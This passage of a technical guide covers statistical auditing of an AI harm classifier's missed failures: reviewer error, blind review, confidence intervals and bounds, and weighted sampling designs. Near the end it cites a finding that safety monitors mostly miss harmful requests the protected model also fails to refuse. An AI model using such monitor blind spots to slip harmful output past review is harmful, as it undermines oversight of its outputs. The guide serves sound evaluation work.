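Suppose reviewers recognise every real failure but wrongly mark as failures 2% of harmless outputs in A, 0.1% in B and 0.01% in C. Their errors add about 376 false misses, raising the average estimate to 756. The false positive rate is 0.038% over the whole population, but 0.24% among the harmless outputs in the sample, because the sample heavily over-represents A. An auditor who used the sample rate in the formula would get an estimate of about −1,600 misses.

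Dobi and colleagues draw the outputs used to check reviewers from the same probability sample and weight them in the same way, so the resulting error rates apply to the population being measured. The auditor could also correct each stratum separately, but few audits would have enough checked labels in each one.

### Second reviews

For rare failures, rechecking the reported failures usually takes less work than estimating a false positive rate. Reviewers in the example would report only six or seven failures, so a second reviewer could read them all, starting with any from C. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, the average number of phantom misses would fall from 1,000 to about one. In practice, some outputs are borderline, and the second reviewer will mark many of those as failures too. If the second reviewer upholds half of the wrong labels, an average of 500 phantom misses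 will remain.

Rechecking only the reported failures also lowers the estimate, because it can remove failures but not add any. Suppose each reviewer independently recognises 90% of harmful outputs. The first reviewer's correct detections then represent 342 of the 380 misses. The second reviewer wrongly clears a tenth of those, leaving 308, and nobody rechecks the outputs that represent the other 38.

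A third reviewer can settle disagreements. With the same error rates, majority decisions would keep about 339 of the 342 real misses and still remove nearly all the false ones.

Recovering the other 38 requires information about the outputs that the first reviewer passed. Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010), in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, proposed having an authoritative reviewer check a sample of the first-round judgements, then using the error rates found to adjust the total. This works when relevant items are fairly common. But in the example, the whole sample from C contains a real failure in only about one audit in eight, so rechecking a tenth of it would almost never find a failure that the first reviewer missed.

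A more practical check is to mix known failures from past incidents into the review queue and count how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognise 81% across two rounds of review, the auditor can divide 308 by 0.81 to get back to 380. The planted outputs do not count towards the estimate. They need to be as hard to recognise as the failures the auditor is looking for, because easier ones would overstate the share of failures that reviewers recognise.

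### Blind review

Reviewers should not know an output's score, its stratum or whether the classifier flagged it. A reviewer who knows the scores expects an output near zero to be harmless and one just below the threshold to be harmful, and these expectations can affect close calls. Reviewers may also have a stake in the result, especially if they work for the company whose classifier they are checking.

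Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe this incentive in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, which covers a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurer. Experienced barristers reviewed documents under ten broad categories. The team estimated a commercial review tool's recall from elusion samples, where marking fewer documents relevant makes recall look higher. In the six categories tested with all three methods, average recall was roughly 70% on the elusion samples, whether the original reviewers or a different pair read them, and 57% with the third method. Part of the gap arises because the third method also counted relevant documents that reviewers had mislabelled or that a rival tool had found. Recall for one vaguely worded category was 98% and 100% on the elusion samples, because reviewers could justify calling almost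 everything in them irrelevant.

So bringing in different reviewers is not enough if they still know what the sample is for. In an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) required each party to draw 300 documents that its reviewers had coded responsive and up to 2,500 that they had coded non-responsive, then merge them into one set. An expert on the case had to code the merged set without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it before. An AI auditor could likewise mix flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue. Reviewing the flagged outputs would also provide the count of caught failures needed to calculate recall, judged by the same standard as the missed ones.

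Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, go further and build blind assessments into the review process. They object to the common practice of using the same review decisions to train the software, decide when to stop and then measure its success. Their two strategies, illustrated with the Irish case, compare the recall of the software-assisted review with what reviewers would have achieved by reading everything. In their view, recall is useful only for comparing methods, since no reviewer's judgement is a perfect standard. For an AI audit, this suggests comparing two classifiers on the same blind verdicts before relying much on either one's absolute miss rate.

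Second reviews should also be blind, although blind reviewers may miss details. In the Legal Track, an annual US evaluation of search methods for litigation, teams could appeal against relevance judgements. In 2009, when the adjudicators could read the grounds for each appeal, 78% of appeals succeeded. In 2010, when they could not see the grounds or tell which documents teams had appealed, only 38% succeeded. The grounds may have swayed the adjudicators in 2009, or the adjudicators in 2010 may have missed details they would have noticed if they had read the grounds. One compromise is to record a blind second verdict, then show the reviewers' reasons only if the two verdicts differ.

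Reviewers' standards can drift apart even with blinding. In one category of the Irish review, a barrister was still marking 97% of documents relevant in a batch where two colleagues found 15% and 3%. Harbison and colleagues detected such drift by having each reviewer also read 10% of a partner's documents. Agreement between partners ranged from 56% to 97% across categories, and quality-control lawyers disagreed with the reviewers about as often as the reviewers disagreed with each other. An auditor should therefore divide each stratum among several reviewers. If one person read all of stratum C, a slightly strict or lenient standard would affect 900,000 outputs.

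### Missing verdicts

Operators often want an estimate before reviewers have finished, and the order of review can bias it. Suppose reviewers in the example take the highest scores first, as Liu says can happen at YouTube. The auditor adds up the weighted failures found so far and multiplies the total by 2,000 over the number of outputs reviewed. Even with perfect reviewers, the estimate would average about 1,900 after stratum A, 900 after A and B, and 380 at the end. On a dashboard, this drop would look like a large improvement, even though only the progress of the review had changed.

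The scaling assumes that the outputs reviewed so far have the same average weight as the full sample, an average of 500. Those in stratum A have a weight of only 47, so they represent 10,000 outputs, not a million. The post-stratified estimator avoids this error as long as harmful outputs in a stratum are no more likely than harmless ones to be missing a verdict.

Second reviews can easily break that condition, because the outputs waiting for one have already been called harmful by a first reviewer. If reviewers have finished all the harmless outputs but 30% of the real failures are still waiting, even the post-stratified estimate averages only 266. For an interim figure, the auditor can count the waiting outputs by their first verdict and label the result provisional.

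Shuffling all the strata into one queue prevents most of the problem, because the outputs reviewed by any point are then a random subset of the whole sample. It also keeps the review blind, since reviewers working down a ranked list can soon guess the scores. If a few verdicts are missing near the deadline, reviewers should finish those in stratum C first, because each could add 662 misses to the total.

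## Putting an interval or an upper bound on the missed failures

With the Neyman allocation from the worked example, an auditor who finds four failures in stratum A and none elsewhere estimates 190 missed failures, with a calculated standard error of 93. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 7 to 372 and excludes the true number, 380.

### Why the usual interval fails

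This result is not unusual. Over many audits, this "95%" interval would contain the true number, 380, only about 67% of the time, and when it missed, it would almost always be too low. The interval contains 380 whenever reviewers find a failure in B or C, but 57% of audits find none there. In those audits, it contains 380 only if reviewers find at least five failures in A.

The calculated standard error is too small because a stratum in which reviewers find no failures adds nothing to it. Liu points out that unequal sampling makes this worse by taking reviews away from the strata where failures are already hard to find.

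Liu simulated the problem at YouTube. When a sample of 1,000 videos contained no violations from the low-risk bucket, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. Samples of 10,000 contained an average of 6.7 violations from that bucket, but about a third contained five or fewer, and in those the standard error was at least 9% too small. In a second simulation, with five strata resembling YouTube's, normal intervals did poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos, or 50 times the budget in the worked example.

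### Jeffreys and stratified Wilson intervals

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are better than the normal interval for a single proportion. The Wilson interval contains every failure rate q within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from q instead of from the observed rate. For 1,359 reviews that found no failures, it runs from 0 to 0.28%, while the normal interval runs from 0 to 0. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Updating a standard prior for the failure rate with the x failures found in n reviews gives a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

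The Wilson method roughly amounts to adding two imaginary failures and two imaginary harmless outputs to the sample, and the Jeffreys method to adding half a failure and half a harmless output. When failures are rare, even half a failure raises the estimate a lot. In stratum C it represents 331 misses, and adding half a failure to each of the three strata raises the average estimate by about 460, more than the true total. In Liu's simulation, Jeffreys intervals from small samples contained the true rate too rarely, and those that did not contain it tended to be too high.

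Liu prefers the stratified Wilson interval, which Xin Yan and Xiao Gang Su published in 2010. It adjusts the imaginary results in each stratum to the width of the overall interval. Sampling errors in different strata partly cancel, so the interval for each stratum can be narrower than a full 95% interval. In the simulation, the stratified Wilson interval contained the true rate slightly more than 95% of the time. With about 25,000 videos, the intervals that did not contain the true rate were too high about as often as they were too low. This is good evidence that the method works at YouTube's volume of reviews, but weaker evidence that it works for an audit of 2,000 outputs with about five expected failures.

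### Gamma methods and the next weight

Gamma methods start from the number of failures found, which follows a Poisson distribution when failures are rare. The auditor wants to bound the expected count, λ. Random arrivals that average one per minute follow the same distribution when counted for λ minutes. If the auditor counts x arrivals, λ must lie between the times of arrivals x and x + 1. The time of arrival x + 1 has a gamma distribution, and its 95th percentile is the upper bound for λ. The bound is 3.0 with no arrivals, which is the rule of three, and 9.15 with four.

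The upper bound therefore always allows for one failure that nobody has found. That failure would have the same weight as any other in a simple random sample, but in a weighted audit it could come from any stratum, so the auditor has to assume a weight for it. This assumed weight is called the next weight and written w\*\*.

Fay and Feuer published the original gamma interval in 1997, for disease rates standardised to a common population. If the failures found have weights w₁ to wₙ, the upper limit is a percentile of a gamma distribution with

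$$\text{mean } w^{**} + \sum_i w_i \qquad \text{and variance } (w^{**})^2 + \sum_i w_i^2.$$

The lower limit comes from the same formulas without w\*\*. Fay and Feuer used the largest possible weight as w\*\*. Later versions use a smaller value, such as the average of the largest and smallest weights, to get a narrower interval.

Chen and colleagues note that nobody has proved that the original method reaches its stated coverage (the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value), although it has in every numerical study. The method can also be too cautious. In simulations of relatively common driving events, an earlier Waymo study, *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), found that 90% gamma intervals had about 98% coverage at low sampling rates and were the widest of those tested. It also found that the upper limits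 of normal intervals can be far too low.

The gamma method can also give contradictory results for a category and a total. Chen and colleagues take 100 events with a weight of 1 each, for which the 90% interval is 84 to 118. They then add a second category containing one event with a weight of 100. The combined lower limit falls to 68, even though adding a category cannot reduce the total. A company that published figures for each harm category and for the total would have trouble explaining this.

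### The exponential bootstrap

Chen and colleagues' exponential bootstrap avoids the contradiction by giving each failure its own random term:

1. List the weights of the failures found, and choose a next weight w\*\*.
2. For each failure, and once more for the unseen one, draw a random number from the exponential distribution with mean one.
3. Multiply each weight by its random number. Add up the results for the failures found to get a lower total, then add the term for the unseen failure to get an upper total.
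4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th percentile of the lower totals and the 97.5th percentile of the upper totals. For an upper bound alone, take the 95th percentile of the upper totals.

The exponential numbers are the waiting times between arrivals in the argument above. Finding another failure adds a positive amount to every total, so neither limit can fall. In the two-category example, the lower limit rises from 84 to 103.

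Chen and colleagues show that several strata together need only one unseen failure, rather than one in each. They place the strata end to end on a single timeline in order of weight, so that only the arrival after the last observed one is missing. This argument does not prove coverage, because it relies on R. A. Fisher's fiducial reasoning, which treats the observed counts as fixed and the unknown rates as random. The case for the method therefore depends on simulations.

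Those simulations compare it with the Poisson bootstrap, which *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications* (2013) uses to set limits in searches for rare events. The Poisson bootstrap multiplies each weight by a random whole number with mean one. It has no term for an unseen failure, so if reviewers find no failures, its interval is 0 to 0. With four failures in stratum A, its 95% upper bound is 379, one less than the true total.

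Each simulated population had about a million candidate events, of which about 1,000 were real. The sampling rate was proportional to r^γ, where r is an event's chance of being real, and the budget ranged from almost nothing to 5% of the candidates. For each setting, Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 samples and calculated 90% intervals. Using the maximum weight as the next weight often makes the upper limit too high to be useful, so they chose a smaller value. They used the larger of two numbers: the biggest weight among the failures found, and an estimate of the root-mean-square weight of the failures that the design tends to find. That estimate requires a value for γ.

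At the smallest budgets, the Poisson bootstrap's intervals missed the true rate almost every time. The exponential bootstrap's coverage stayed close to 90% in most settings with defensive sampling (γ = 0.1) and optimal sampling (γ = 0.5). With greedy sampling (γ = 0.9), its intervals were too wide at the smallest budgets and then somewhat too narrow, but coverage soon recovered as the budget grew. An adapted gamma method did even better with defensive sampling but fell well short of 90% coverage with greedy sampling.

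These results assume that the analyst knows γ. When the true γ was 0.9 and the analyst assumed 0.5, more than 35% of the 90% intervals missed the true rate at some budgets between 0.06% and 0.2%. In a population of a million, those budgets are 600 to 2,000 reviews, which is the range of the audit in the worked example. In another test, the sampling rate was greedy but did not follow the assumed formula, and no method was reliable until the budget was fairly large.

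Waymo's own data show how much one heavily weighted event can matter. For the category with 38 lightly weighted events, the 90% exponential-bootstrap interval was 149 to 472. Adding the single event with a weight of 385 changed it to 226 to 2,060. (The paper's table gives the combined estimate as 385, but the weights in its appendix add up to 615.)

The choice of next weight makes a similar difference in the worked example. Assuming γ = 0.5, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a next weight of about 137, and four failures in A then give an upper bound of about 640. This is above the true total of 380, but the formula assumes that C's failure rate is as low as its sampling rate implies. If C contained 900 misses instead of 90, the true total would be 1,190, and the bound would be too low in about one audit in five. An auditor who suspects that the score is badly wrong about C should use the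 largest weight instead.

### Upper bounds for the three designs

These are the one-sided 95% upper bounds for a typical result from each design, with the design's largest weight as the next weight:

| Design | Failures found | Estimated misses | Largest weight | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Neyman | 4 in A | 190 | 662 | 2,200 |
| Crowded | 32 in A | 200 | 9,000 | 27,000 |

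When all the failures found have weights much smaller than the largest weight, the bound is close to the estimate plus three times the largest weight. With Neyman allocation, that is 190 + 3 × 662, or 2,176. The crowded design found 32 failures and correctly estimates the 200 misses in A, but its bound is very high because 100 clean reviews provide very little information about 900,000 outputs.

Neyman allocation estimates the total as precisely as about 4,300 uniform reviews would, yet it bounds the total less tightly than 2,000 uniform reviews do. Averaged over all the samples each design could produce, the upper bound is about 2,100 for uniform sampling and 2,500 for Neyman allocation, so the result in the table is not just luck. Neyman allocation takes only 441 reviews from stratum C because failures there are rare. Without an assumption about C, the upper bound has to allow for failures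 being more common there, and fewer reviews make that harder to rule out.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for failures in simulated systems. It replaces binomial bounds, which no longer apply once results have unequal weights, with a bound that depends explicitly on the largest weight. A defensive mixture helps because it limits that weight. Reserving a quarter of the crowded design's reviews for uniform sampling lowers its largest weight to 1,714 and its typical bound from 27,000 to about 5,300.

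Bounding each stratum separately and adding the results is valid, but the total bound is looser than necessary. To keep the overall risk of error at 5%, the auditor would have to limit the risk in each stratum to a third of that, and the Neyman result would then give a total bound of about 4,100 instead of 2,200.

### Intervals for recall

If reviewers have checked every flagged output, an upper bound on the misses gives a lower bound on recall. The classifier in the example correctly flagged 1,520 harmful outputs, so an upper bound of 2,200 misses means its recall is at least 1,520/3,720, or 41%. The uniform sample with no failures gives a lower bound of 50%, and the crowded design gives 5%, compared with a true recall of 80%.

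If the auditor has sampled the flagged outputs rather than reviewing all of them, both totals are uncertain. Webber compared nine intervals for this situation, and the normal interval did badly. When reviewers find no misses, it gives a recall of 100% plus or minus zero, and for one team in the 2009 Legal Track it gave an upper limit of 107%. In simulations based on large legal collections, 95% normal intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average.

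Webber recommends simulating the total number of failures in the flagged and unflagged groups. Suppose reviewers found x failures among n outputs sampled from a group of N. The auditor draws a plausible number of failures for the N − n unread outputs from a beta-binomial distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, then adds the x already found. This distribution accounts for uncertainty about the failure rate and for the limited number of unread outputs. Doing this for both groups gives one plausible value of recall. The interval is the middle 95% of 40,000 such values, with the upper limit set to 100% if the unflagged sample contained no failures. Average coverage was 95% in all three of Webber's scenarios.

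The same method works with strata, with a separate number drawn for each one, but the extra half-failures again cause a problem. Webber's simulations drew a simple random sample from each of the two groups. In the worked example, the half-failures in the three unflagged strata add about 460 misses on average, which makes the recall estimate too low.

Webber found that, for a given number of reviews, drawing 20% from the flagged outputs and 80% from the unflagged ones gave nearly the narrowest recall intervals in the cases tested. This split makes the estimate of how many flagged outputs are harmful less precise. Webber also warns that one-sided bounds need separate testing, because a two-sided interval can have the right coverage overall while one of its limits is wrong too often.

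### Looking at the results more than once

All the intervals so far assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and calculates the result once. But an auditor may watch a dashboard and stop when the result looks good enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary interval may then lose its coverage guarantee.

Suppose an auditor samples uniformly to show, with at most a 5% chance of a false success, that there are fewer than 1,500 misses. The auditor stops and declares success if the first 2,000 reviews contain no failures, the first 3,170 or so contain only one, the first 4,200 contain two, or the first 5,180 contain three. Any one of these results would justify the claim if the auditor had planned to check only at that point. But with all four checks, the chance of a false success is about 11% if there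 are actually 1,500 misses.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore stop at any time for any reason. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) constructs one for auditors who check a company's transactions. The term "risk-limiting" comes from election audits that check an announced result against a sample of ballots. A financial auditor estimates the share of the money that the company has misstated, so larger transactions count for more, much as replies with more views do in an audit weighted by views.

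Their method imagines a gambler for every possible miss rate m. Each gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the true rate is lower than m. Leaving out an adjustment for outputs already read, the gambler's wealth W after review t is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl[1 - \lambda_t\,(Z_t - m)\bigr].$$

Here λ is the size of the bet. Z is zero if the reviewed output is harmless, and 1/(Nq) if it is a failure, where q was the chance of selecting that output on that draw. If m is the true rate, Z equals m on average and the game is fair. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler in a fair game ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The auditor therefore rules out every m whose gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the true rate has at least a 95% chance of never being ruled out. (For a two-sided interval, other gamblers bet that the rate is higher than m, and the two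 groups share the 5% risk.)

The largest weight limits the bet here too, because a gambler's wealth must never go below zero, even after a failure with that weight. With the biggest bet allowed, 2,000 uniform reviews with no failures give a bound of 1,500, just as the rule of three does. If the auditor picks the stratum at random for each draw, with the Neyman probabilities, four failures in A again give a bound of about 2,200. But a single failure from C would then leave every gambler with nothing, and the bound could never improve again. Halving the bets leaves the gamblers with some wealth after such a failure, but raises the two bounds to about 3,000 and 4,200. Shekhar and colleagues adjust each bet to the results so far.

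Several papers find that very unequal sampling can make a confidence sequence narrow more slowly. Hsu and Shekhar tested adaptive methods for choosing a language model's benchmark questions, and uniform sampling worked better on some datasets. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, warns that a design with low variance but a few very large weights can widen the interval. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the width of simple confidence sequences scales with the largest weight, while betting methods adapt to the observed variance and can be much tighter.

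Shekhar and colleagues also consider how an auditor should use an AI system's predictions of which transactions are wrong. Sampling in proportion to value times predicted error works well if every prediction is within a known percentage of the truth. No realistic harm classifier could meet that condition, because it would have to score every harmless output at exactly zero. For less reliable predictions, they sample by value alone and use the predictions to cancel some of the random variation in the results. They estimate from the reviews how much to rely on the predictions, and ignore them if they are useless.

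Confidence sequences can need relatively few reviews when errors are common. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, checked 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya. Their method combined a Neyman-like allocation, updated after every review, with some uniform sampling. It needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier confidence sequence. But two percentage points of a million outputs is 20,000, so that precision would be too coarse for counting 380 misses.

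An auditor who plans only a few looks may do better with the simpler method of dividing the 5% risk among them. With four planned looks, each gets 1.25%, and the 3.0 in the rule of three becomes 4.4. If the first look comes after 2,000 clean uniform reviews, the bound is about 2,200 misses instead of 1,500. The auditor can then stop or continue to the next planned look.

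## How much yield and precision improve in practice

Published results on weighted sampling report three gains: a higher yield of failures from the same number of reviews, a narrower interval around the estimate, and fewer reviews for an interval of the same width. The last two both follow from the factor by which the variance falls. The gain in yield is separate and usually the largest.

### Converting one gain into another

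Let F be the variance of the estimate under uniform sampling divided by its variance under the weighted design, with the same number of reviews in both. A confidence interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the weighted design's interval is 1/√F as wide as the one from uniform sampling. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of reviews, so the weighted design needs 1/F as many reviews as uniform sampling for the same precision.

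In the worked example, Neyman allocation reduces the standard error from 436 to 296, so F is about 2.2. The auditor can either get a 32% narrower interval with the same 2,000 reviews or keep the old width with about 920. The expected number of misses found also rises by a factor of 6.3.

When failures are rare in every stratum, the variance cannot fall by a larger factor than the yield rises. If an audit finds k failures with equal weights, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, so finding six times as many would cut the variance sixfold. Unequal weights always make the reduction smaller. Under Neyman allocation the weights run from 47 to 662, so a 6.3-fold increase in yield cuts the variance only 2.2-fold. A design can even raise the yield and increase the variance. The crowded design, with 80% of its reviews in stratum A, finds 42 times as many failures as uniform sampling but has more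 than four times the variance.

### YouTube and Pinterest

Liu reports that importance sampling with post-stratification at YouTube more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the interval by more than 30%, presumably compared with uniform sampling. Doubling a uniform sample would narrow the interval by 29%, so the new design was as precise as a uniform sample slightly more than twice as large.

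At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared two ways of sampling content with the same labelling budget over a year of daily runs. One sampled in proportion to views, and the other in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score. Using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. They don't report how much the intervals narrowed in production. The ceiling implies that they narrowed by at most about 59% in the first area and 70% in the other two, and the true figures could be much lower.

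They do report both for their simulation, which has 300,000 items, of which 0.5% are violations, and a budget of 10,000 labels. The last two columns below are calculated from the relative widths they give.

| How the simulation sampled | Violations in sample | Interval width | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| By views only | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| By views × score | 1.9% | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Same, moderately degraded score | 1.2% | 0.69 | 2.1 |
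| Same, severely degraded score | 0.8% | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| By views × score to the fourth power | 20% | 1.57 | 0.4 |

With a good score, the variance fell by nearly as much as the yield rose. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the yield fortyfold, but the interval became 57% wider than with no score because a few violations with enormous weights dominated each estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but most of the gain in precision disappeared. The effective sample size barely changed, so a dashboard showing only that number would not have revealed the problem. They recommend also tracking the number of violations found.

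Pinterest and YouTube also work on a different scale from the audit in the example. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of the three areas and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. Detecting changes of that size requires the equivalent of roughly 500 to 900 equally weighted violations a day, according to Dobi and colleagues' planning formulas. An auditor with 2,000 reviews could match YouTube's relative gain and still have a standard error equal to 78% of the total, as the Neyman design does.

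### The 85% saving

Merlo and colleagues report that stratified sampling can reduce human review by up to 85%. Yield did not improve, because they sampled each stratum in proportion to its size. They estimated the mean absolute error of an LLM's relevance grades, which is the average distance between its grade and a person's. Reviewing continued until the calculated 95% interval extended no more than 0.05 either side of the estimate.

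Stratified sampling did best with Qwen3 30B on the TREC Robust 2004 collection, where it needed 115 labels on average, compared with 824 for simple random sampling. The strata combined the LLM's grade with the probability it gave to that grade. With strata of this kind, the smallest saving across models and collections was 19%. One other stratification needed slightly more labels than random sampling.

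The saving in labels also depended on the quantity being estimated. For Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, stratifying by grade on TREC Robust 2004 increased the number of labels needed for all three LLMs. For Mistral 7B, the number rose from 1,298 to 3,025 with two strata. For Qwen, the true kappa was 0.21, but the stratified estimates averaged 0.15 with two strata and 0.13 with three, both outside the 0.05 margin of error the procedure was meant to guarantee.

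Very little of this applies to missed failures. Proportional allocation helped with the LLMs' errors because they were common enough, but in the worked example it would save only about 20 of 2,000 reviews. A margin of 0.05 on a failure rate would equal 50,000 outputs per million.

### Results on classifier errors

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, from Amazon, measures F directly on six datasets. For its non-adaptive designs, F ranges from 0.9, slightly worse than random sampling, to 9.3. The dataset most like an audit comes from a production system that misclassified 0.44% of 342,035 items. On that dataset, combining strata with score-based sampling gave an F of 6.3 with 500 labels and 4.5 with 2,500.

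Another row of the same results suggests that this finding, though encouraging for rare failures, may not transfer to unflagged outputs. Stratification alone, with proportional allocation, gave an F of about 2.5. When errors are this rare, proportional allocation can do that only if at least one stratum has an error rate of around 60%. The strata crossed the model's prediction with its version, so that stratum was probably one where the model predicted the rare class and was usually wrong. Those errors are false alarms, which an audit of unflagged outputs doesn't include. In such an audit, only groups such as outputs that moderators cleared could have failure rates nearly as high.

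The gain depends more on the predictor of errors than on the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Fogliato and colleagues found that stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as random sampling when the strata came from predictions of where the model would be right. The Amazon paper used the same collection but a different model and strata based on image brightness, and its F never exceeded 1.7.

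A fair comparison must also hold the number of reviews fixed. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) compares risk-weighted samples with random samples of 5% and 10% in a simulated marketplace with counterfeit listings. One risk-weighted design had lower error than both random samples, which Leipus attributes to targeting. But that design sampled 95% of the listings that a classifier flagged and 20% of the rest, so its sample was at least twice as large as the larger random one. The result therefore doesn't show whether targeting would have helped with the same number of reviews.

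### What an audit of unflagged outputs loses

YouTube and Pinterest estimate how common violations are in all their content, including the items their classifiers score highest. Those items are easy to find and contain many of the violations, so oversampling them helps a lot. An audit of unflagged outputs excludes these high-scoring items, so it can't benefit from oversampling them.

In the worked example, suppose the classifier flagged 2,000 outputs, 1,520 of them correctly, and the auditor wanted to estimate the total number of harmful outputs, flagged or not. With the flagged outputs as a fourth stratum, Neyman allocation would find about 25 times as many failures as uniform sampling, and F would be 9.6. With the same classifier and score bands but only the unflagged outputs, it finds 6.3 times as many, and F is 2.2.

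Pinterest's simulation can be restricted to unflagged items in the same way. The simulation assumes a score that separates violations from other content very well. An item scoring 0.8 is a violation about 72% of the time, and an item scoring 0.2 is a violation about once in 100,000 times. A classifier that flagged everything at 0.5 or above would catch about 97% of violations. Among the remaining items, sampling by views and score would raise the yield 2.3-fold and narrow the interval by about a third, compared with 3.8-fold and 46% across all items. Even these gains are optimistic, because the simulation assumes that the score still ranks the missed violations properly, which real scores often fail to do.

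The company figures are also subject to a selection effect, because they come from systems that worked well enough to stay in production. A team whose risk score proved useless would have had little reason to write about it.

Reviewers' mistakes can remove the gain. If reviewers have a false positive rate of 0.1%, the standard error in the example is about 840 under Neyman allocation, no better than the 830 under uniform sampling, because oversampling stratum A does not help measure phantom misses. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and that adding labels does not help when labelling quality is the limiting factor. In Leipus's simulation, more accurate moderators reduced the variance at every level of prevalence.

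### Forecasting the gain

An auditor can estimate both gains before committing to a design. The inputs are each stratum's share of the unflagged outputs, W_h, its share of the reviews, a_h, and a guess at its miss rate, p_h. The overall miss rate is p = ΣW_h p_h. Then

$$\text{yield gain} = \frac{\sum_h a_h\,p_h}{p}, \qquad F = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sum_h W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)/a_h}.$$

With Neyman allocation, the second formula simplifies to

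$$F = \frac{p(1-p)}{\left(\sum_h W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}\right)^2}.$$

In the example, the numerator is 0.00038. The three terms in the sum are 0.0014, 0.0028 and 0.0090. They add up to 0.0132, and its square is about 0.000175. Dividing the numerator by that square gives 2.2.

The forecast shrinks quickly as the strata's miss rates converge. The table below keeps the stratum sizes and the total of 380 misses fixed, and moves each stratum's miss rate halfway, three-quarters of the way, and all the way to the average.

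| Miss rates in A, B, C | Misses in A | Yield gain | F | Interval narrower by | Reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 0.1%, 0.01% | 200 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 32% | 54% |
| 1.02%, 0.069%, 0.024% | 102 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.53%, 0.054%, 0.031% | 53 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.038% in all three | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, an output in A is still 17 times as likely to be a failure as one in C, but the design saves only 8% of the reviews because stratum A is so small that most of the misses are outside it. Fogliato and colleagues found no gain at all from stratifying on predicted accuracy in a dataset called Dmlab Frames, because the predicted accuracy was about the same for images the model got right and images it got wrong.

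A quicker check uses only the largest stratum. If it contains a share W of the outputs and a share m of the misses, F cannot exceed 1/(W × m) when failures are rare, because the auditor would still have to measure that stratum even if the others required no auditing. In the example, C has 90% of the outputs and 24% of the misses, so no allocation could raise F above 4.7. If C had half of the misses, the limit would be 2.2.

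The forecast is unreliable mainly because it depends on a guess for the failure rate in C. With the rates in A and B set to their true values, a guess of 0.001% for C gives a forecast of 5.9, the true rate of 0.01% gives 2.2, and a guess of 0.1% gives 1.1. A pilot will rarely narrow this range, since 500 reviews in C would usually find no failures. In that case, entering a rate of zero gives a forecast of 16, while counting half a failure gives 1.1.

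Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that use a pilot to decide how to divide participants between treatment and control groups. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split. This happens when the two groups vary about equally, or when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Rare failures have extremely high kurtosis, about 10,000 in stratum C compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Neyman allocation also assigns no participants in the main experiment to a group whose pilot results show no variation, as *When and How to Pilot* (2026) notes, just as it assigns no reviews to an empty stratum.

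Pinterest avoids forecasting by running both sampling schemes for a few days at the full budget and comparing the results. An auditor with 2,000 reviews can't do this, because the uniform sample would probably contain one miss or none. The auditor can instead calculate the forecast for several plausible miss rates in C and choose a design that is still acceptable at the highest of them.

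## When missed failures sit where the audit rarely looks

An auditor who allocates reviews by classifier score assumes that few failures have low scores. In the worked example this assumption holds, because the 900,000 outputs in stratum C contain only 90 of the 380 misses. If C's failure rate were 0.1%, the same as B's, instead of 0.01%, C would contain 900 misses and the total would be 1,190.

When harmful outputs lack the usual cues, a real classifier's missed failures can sit where the audit rarely looks. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that safety monitors tend to miss the harmful requests that the model they protect also fails to refuse.

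### The designs with 900 misses in C

The auditor doesn't know about the extra misses and uses the same designs as before. The table adds one more design, in which the auditor skips C and moves the 100 reviews the crowded design assigns there to B.

| Design | Reviews in C | Audits that find no failure in C | Misses added by one failure in C | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
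| C skipped | 0 | 100% | – | 290 | 150 |
| Crowded | 100 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,190 | 2,850 |
| Neyman | 1,359 | 26% | 662 | 1,190 | 790 |
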